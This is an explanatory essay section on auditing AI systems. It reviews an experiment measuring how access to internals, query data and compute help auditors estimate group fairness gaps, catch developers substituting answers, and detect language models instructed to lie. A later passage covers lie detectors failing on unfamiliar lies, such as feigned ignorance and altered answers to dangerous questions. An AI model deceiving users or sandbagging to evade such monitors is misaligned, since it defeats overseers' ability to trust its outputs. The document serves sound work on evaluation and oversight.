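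The experiment used two measures of success. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the auditor's estimate and the true value, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that the auditor finds a randomly chosen bad answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### The gap between two groups

In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between how often a model said yes to two groups of people. If a model says yes to 50% of one group and 42% of the other, the gap is 0.08. New York's hiring audits compare the same kind of rates, but divide them instead of subtracting. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models to answer yes or no about invented people, each described by five numbers, including one for the person's group. They rewarded some models for treating the groups differently and penalised others for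 it, so the gaps varied widely.

The auditor received between 4 and 100 answers at a time. More answers reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if its network was reasonably large. A larger network reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of answers. Access to the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone. If an auditor splits n queries evenly between the two groups and counts the yeses, the typical error is about 1/√n when the true rates are near 50%. That is 0.10 with 100 queries and 0.05 with 400, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

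Such an auditor would need hardly any computing power, so the benefit of a larger network is probably due partly to the design of the experiment. With 100 answers, the auditor's network received 5,450 numbers, most of them distances between pairs of answers. The smallest networks had only one unit in each layer to process them.

Another kind of access can reduce the data an auditor needs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) analyses audits in which the developer evaluates the model on a large sample and the auditor checks the developer's claims. To detect a discrepancy of size g, an auditor who can only draw people at random from a real population needs a number of records proportional to 1/g², while an auditor who can tell a data generator exactly which records to produce needs a number proportional to 1/g. Ignoring constants, detecting a discrepancy of 0.05 takes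 400 records in the first case and 20 in the second. However, the result in the second case describes the generator's population, which may differ from the real one.

The same analysis includes a way to share the work of evaluation. The parties can publicly select one large sample, the developer can evaluate the model on it once, and each later auditor can check the results with a small number of evaluations.

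### Answers that belong to a different input

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats. The auditor asks how a model classifies one person, and the developer sends back the model's answer for somebody else. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small models for this task. To make the cheating hard to detect, they chose substitutes who were as similar as possible to the real person and whom the model classified the opposite way with about the same confidence.

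An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of how many answers it had or how large its network was. Seeing the model's score behind each answer added 0.08 on average across the amounts of data and computing power. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, bringing the auditor's average to about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details about the person that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger network rarely helped.

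How much access helped the auditor also depended on how skilful the cheating was. The researchers had tried a simple method, substituting the most similar person who got the opposite answer. Such people tend to be borderline cases, with scores close to zero, so an auditor who could see the scores caught the substitutions almost every time.

The result of 0.50 is probably too pessimistic for many real audits. Each small model followed its own randomly generated rule, so neither answer about a given person was surprising. If a bank's software seemed to approve loans for people with no income, an auditor would be suspicious without seeing its internals. A real auditor could also compare the developer's answers with the decisions that customers had received.

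The imaginary developer, however, made its cheating easier to detect by sending the auditor the true internals for the wrong person. A more determined developer might falsify the internals too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a yes to a no, but they didn't test it. An auditor who can run the model independently, as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute did with Google's small model in a secure enclave, has less need to detect substitutions.

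### Lies told by language models

The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A user asked each model whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", was true. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

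The table shows the average AUROC across the four models, for the largest auditor network.

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

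An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one of the model's hidden layers scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both 3,000 transcripts and that layer, the auditor scored 0.98, and five more layers improved its score by only about 0.01. Goyal and colleagues call the single layer the "first" because their auditor receives it first, but it is the one nearest the output, 97% of the way through the model. Making the auditor's network 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035, and a simple statistical method with no hidden layers of its own did about as well as the best networks.

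How well extra data made up for a lack of access to hidden layers varied between models. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.88, while 100 transcripts with one layer gave 0.98. On Mistral, the larger number of transcripts gave 0.88 and the layer gave 0.85. A developer's offer of extra data instead of internals would therefore have helped Mistral's auditor but not Qwen's, and neither auditor could have known this before somebody ran the experiment.

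The comparison is unfair to the auditors who saw only text, because the network received a compressed count of the words without their order and had no general knowledge. One of Llama's lies was that Bishkek is "a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". Anyone who knows that Bishkek is the capital of Kyrgyzstan could catch that from the text alone, and so could another language model.

The hidden layers may also have given the auditor too much information. They came from a model that had been given the secret instructions, so the auditor could have learned to detect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. Goyal and colleagues raise this possibility, and the next part of their experiment makes it more plausible.

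### New kinds of lie

They tested the same auditors, without further training, on kinds of lie the auditors hadn't seen. In one, the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question after a user announced a harmful purpose. In another, the model gave a different answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question than it gave under neutral conditions. In the last, the model contradicted its usual description of itself, for example by claiming to be selfish when it normally claimed to be supportive.

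With 3,000 transcripts and every layer, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice questions, the auditors did no better than guessing for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). They did slightly better on those two models, at 0.57 and 0.56, when they could see only the text and the word probabilities.

More data didn't help the auditors on average either. With all the layers available, those trained on 100 transcripts averaged 0.70 on new kinds of lie, and those trained on 3,000 averaged 0.67. They probably learned more about one particular kind of lie from the extra examples. The results were uneven, however. Gemma's auditor improved with more data, and Qwen's auditor reached 0.87 on false denials of knowledge.

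An auditor who uses access and data to look for a known fault may therefore gain little protection against a related fault that nobody has thought of. The statement "we tested for lying" could be accurate if the test used only true-or-false questions about cities, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about what the model does when someone asks for help with a weapon.

Even the score of 0.98 would be less impressive in practice, because lies are probably much rarer there than in the experiment, where they made up about half the replies. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. It would catch 90 lies but also flag 495 honest replies, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

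### Small models and labelled examples

The models in the first two tasks each had fewer than 900 adjustable numbers, while a frontier model has many billions. The fairness result should still hold for larger models that give yes or no answers, because the argument about averages doesn't depend on size. It is much harder to say whether the layer nearest the input would help an auditor catch cheating by the developer of a large language model.

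All the auditors also learned from labelled examples. The network that estimated gaps first trained on 1,155 models whose gaps the researchers already knew. A real auditor usually has one model and no labelled examples. The researchers could create labelled examples of lies by instructing the models to deceive, but nobody can do this for a fault they haven't thought of.

The finding that computing power matters little for two of the tasks applies only to the size of the auditor's network. Even the largest network in the lie task was tiny, with about 30,000 adjustable numbers. The finding doesn't account for the computing needed to run the model under audit, and Llama needed at least two expensive graphics processors. It also doesn't account for the computing needed to read transcripts. The investigators of OpenAI's agents needed a great deal of it, so the finding would have been of little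 use to them.

Goyal and colleagues describe their best scores as a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, since someone may invent a better method. This applies particularly to the auditors who saw only text.

### Casper and colleagues' argument after the experiment

The second task supports Casper and colleagues most clearly. They warned that developers could adjust a model's answers to known tests, and in this task an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could not detect carefully chosen false ones. The third task also supports them, but the weak text-only auditor and the secret instructions probably exaggerate the advantage of internal access.

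The first task counts against their general claim that white-box and outside-the-box access are "necessary but not sufficient for rigor", because an auditor can rigorously measure a gap between two groups without any view of the model's internals. More access also isn't always better. In the lie task, most of the benefit came from one layer, and the additional layers made the results worse for some new kinds of lie.

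However, the experiment left out most of the access that Casper and colleagues asked for. Its auditors never used gradients, fine-tuned a model, read a document or searched training data. Casper and colleagues class seeing a model's internal activity as only grey-box access, so the experiment hardly tested their case for white-box access.

Other evidence is mixed. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted faults in 24 models that predict outcomes for stroke patients, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could query each model for predictions but see nothing else, found the planted fault in 69 of 72 attempts. A program they had written for the purpose found all 24. In an earlier study, they found that a language model with a calculating tool audited simulated networks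 equally well with or without access to their weights.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 the researchers could check, 60% failed, mostly because the irregularity was real but too small to count. The stroke models took only 25 inputs, many of them yes-or-no facts about a patient, so an auditor could search the possible inputs fairly thoroughly. That is harder with a chatbot, which accepts any text. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes this point about tests for dangerous abilities, where the result depends on how the evaluator tries to draw the ability out.

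Fairness audits of language models may need more access than Goyal and colleagues' first task suggests. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) simulated four uses of language models: criminal trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They removed explicit signs of gender or another protected trait from each case, found the model's internal representation of the trait, and shifted it in either direction. If the decision changed, it depended on the trait. This method consistently revealed substantial dependence on protected traits, even where black-box tests showed little or none.

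Cyberey and colleagues found that a different black-box test, which changed the text in other ways, also exposed bias that the ordinary test had missed. This weakens an objection that a defender of black-box audits could raise, that an internal dependence does no harm if it never affects a real decision. The bias was detectable in the outputs, but the ordinary test wasn't suited to finding it. Internal access can therefore be valuable even when the final proof comes from outputs, because it helps the auditor decide what to test.

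### Access for each part of the scope

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules on auditing specify the whole combination of access, data and computing power for each objective, instead of specifying access alone. They audited one property at a time and never made an auditor divide resources among several, so their experiment did not test breadth. Still, it is reasonable to infer that a wide audit needs different resources for different parameters. For the invented clinic chatbot, the needs might look like this:

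| Question about the chatbot | What would probably help most | What would probably add little |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refer women to a doctor less often than men with the same symptoms? | Records of many real conversations | The model's internals |
| Did the answers that the developer supplied really come from the model? | The model's internals, or a way to run it independently | Thousands more supplied answers |
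| Does it tell patients things that it has the information to know are false? | One layer near the output, and labelled examples of that kind of lie | Deeper layers |
| Did a manager overrule a warning about wrong doses? | Minutes, messages and interviews | Everything the experiment varied |

A single level of access for the whole audit would be more than some of these questions need and too little for others. Opening the model's internals for all four would expose the developer's secrets without helping the auditor answer the first or the last. If the developer allowed only queries, the auditor might be unable to answer the second. The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* have the same drawback, because they raise access for the audit as a whole.

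An auditor who measures more parameters doesn't always have to divide the data among them. Suppose an auditor can make 1,000 queries and wants to measure ten gaps between groups. With 100 separate queries for each gap, the typical error is about 0.10. But if the auditor knows the sex, age group and other relevant traits of each person, all 1,000 answers can be used to measure every gap, with a typical error of about 0.03 when the groups are of equal size. A long list of questions about one set of records can therefore take far less work than a list half as long in which every question needs a different kind of evidence.

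Developers can also restrict an audit in ways that the access level in the contract doesn't show. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside evaluators who face very low limits on how fast they can send queries, and companies that update a model partway through an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. If a contract promises black-box access but not a number of queries, an auditor may be limited to 50 queries an hour and may lack the data for even a simple fairness test.

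Matching access to each parameter works only for parameters that somebody has already listed. In the game with the hidden aim, the teams that succeeded could search the model's training data, and they didn't know beforehand what they would find. If an auditor had to justify each kind of access by naming the fault it would reveal, it could never justify searching for unknown faults. One compromise is to start with the access that each listed question needs and let the auditor demand more when the evidence raises doubts. The European rules for auditing online platforms already take this approach to testing algorithms.
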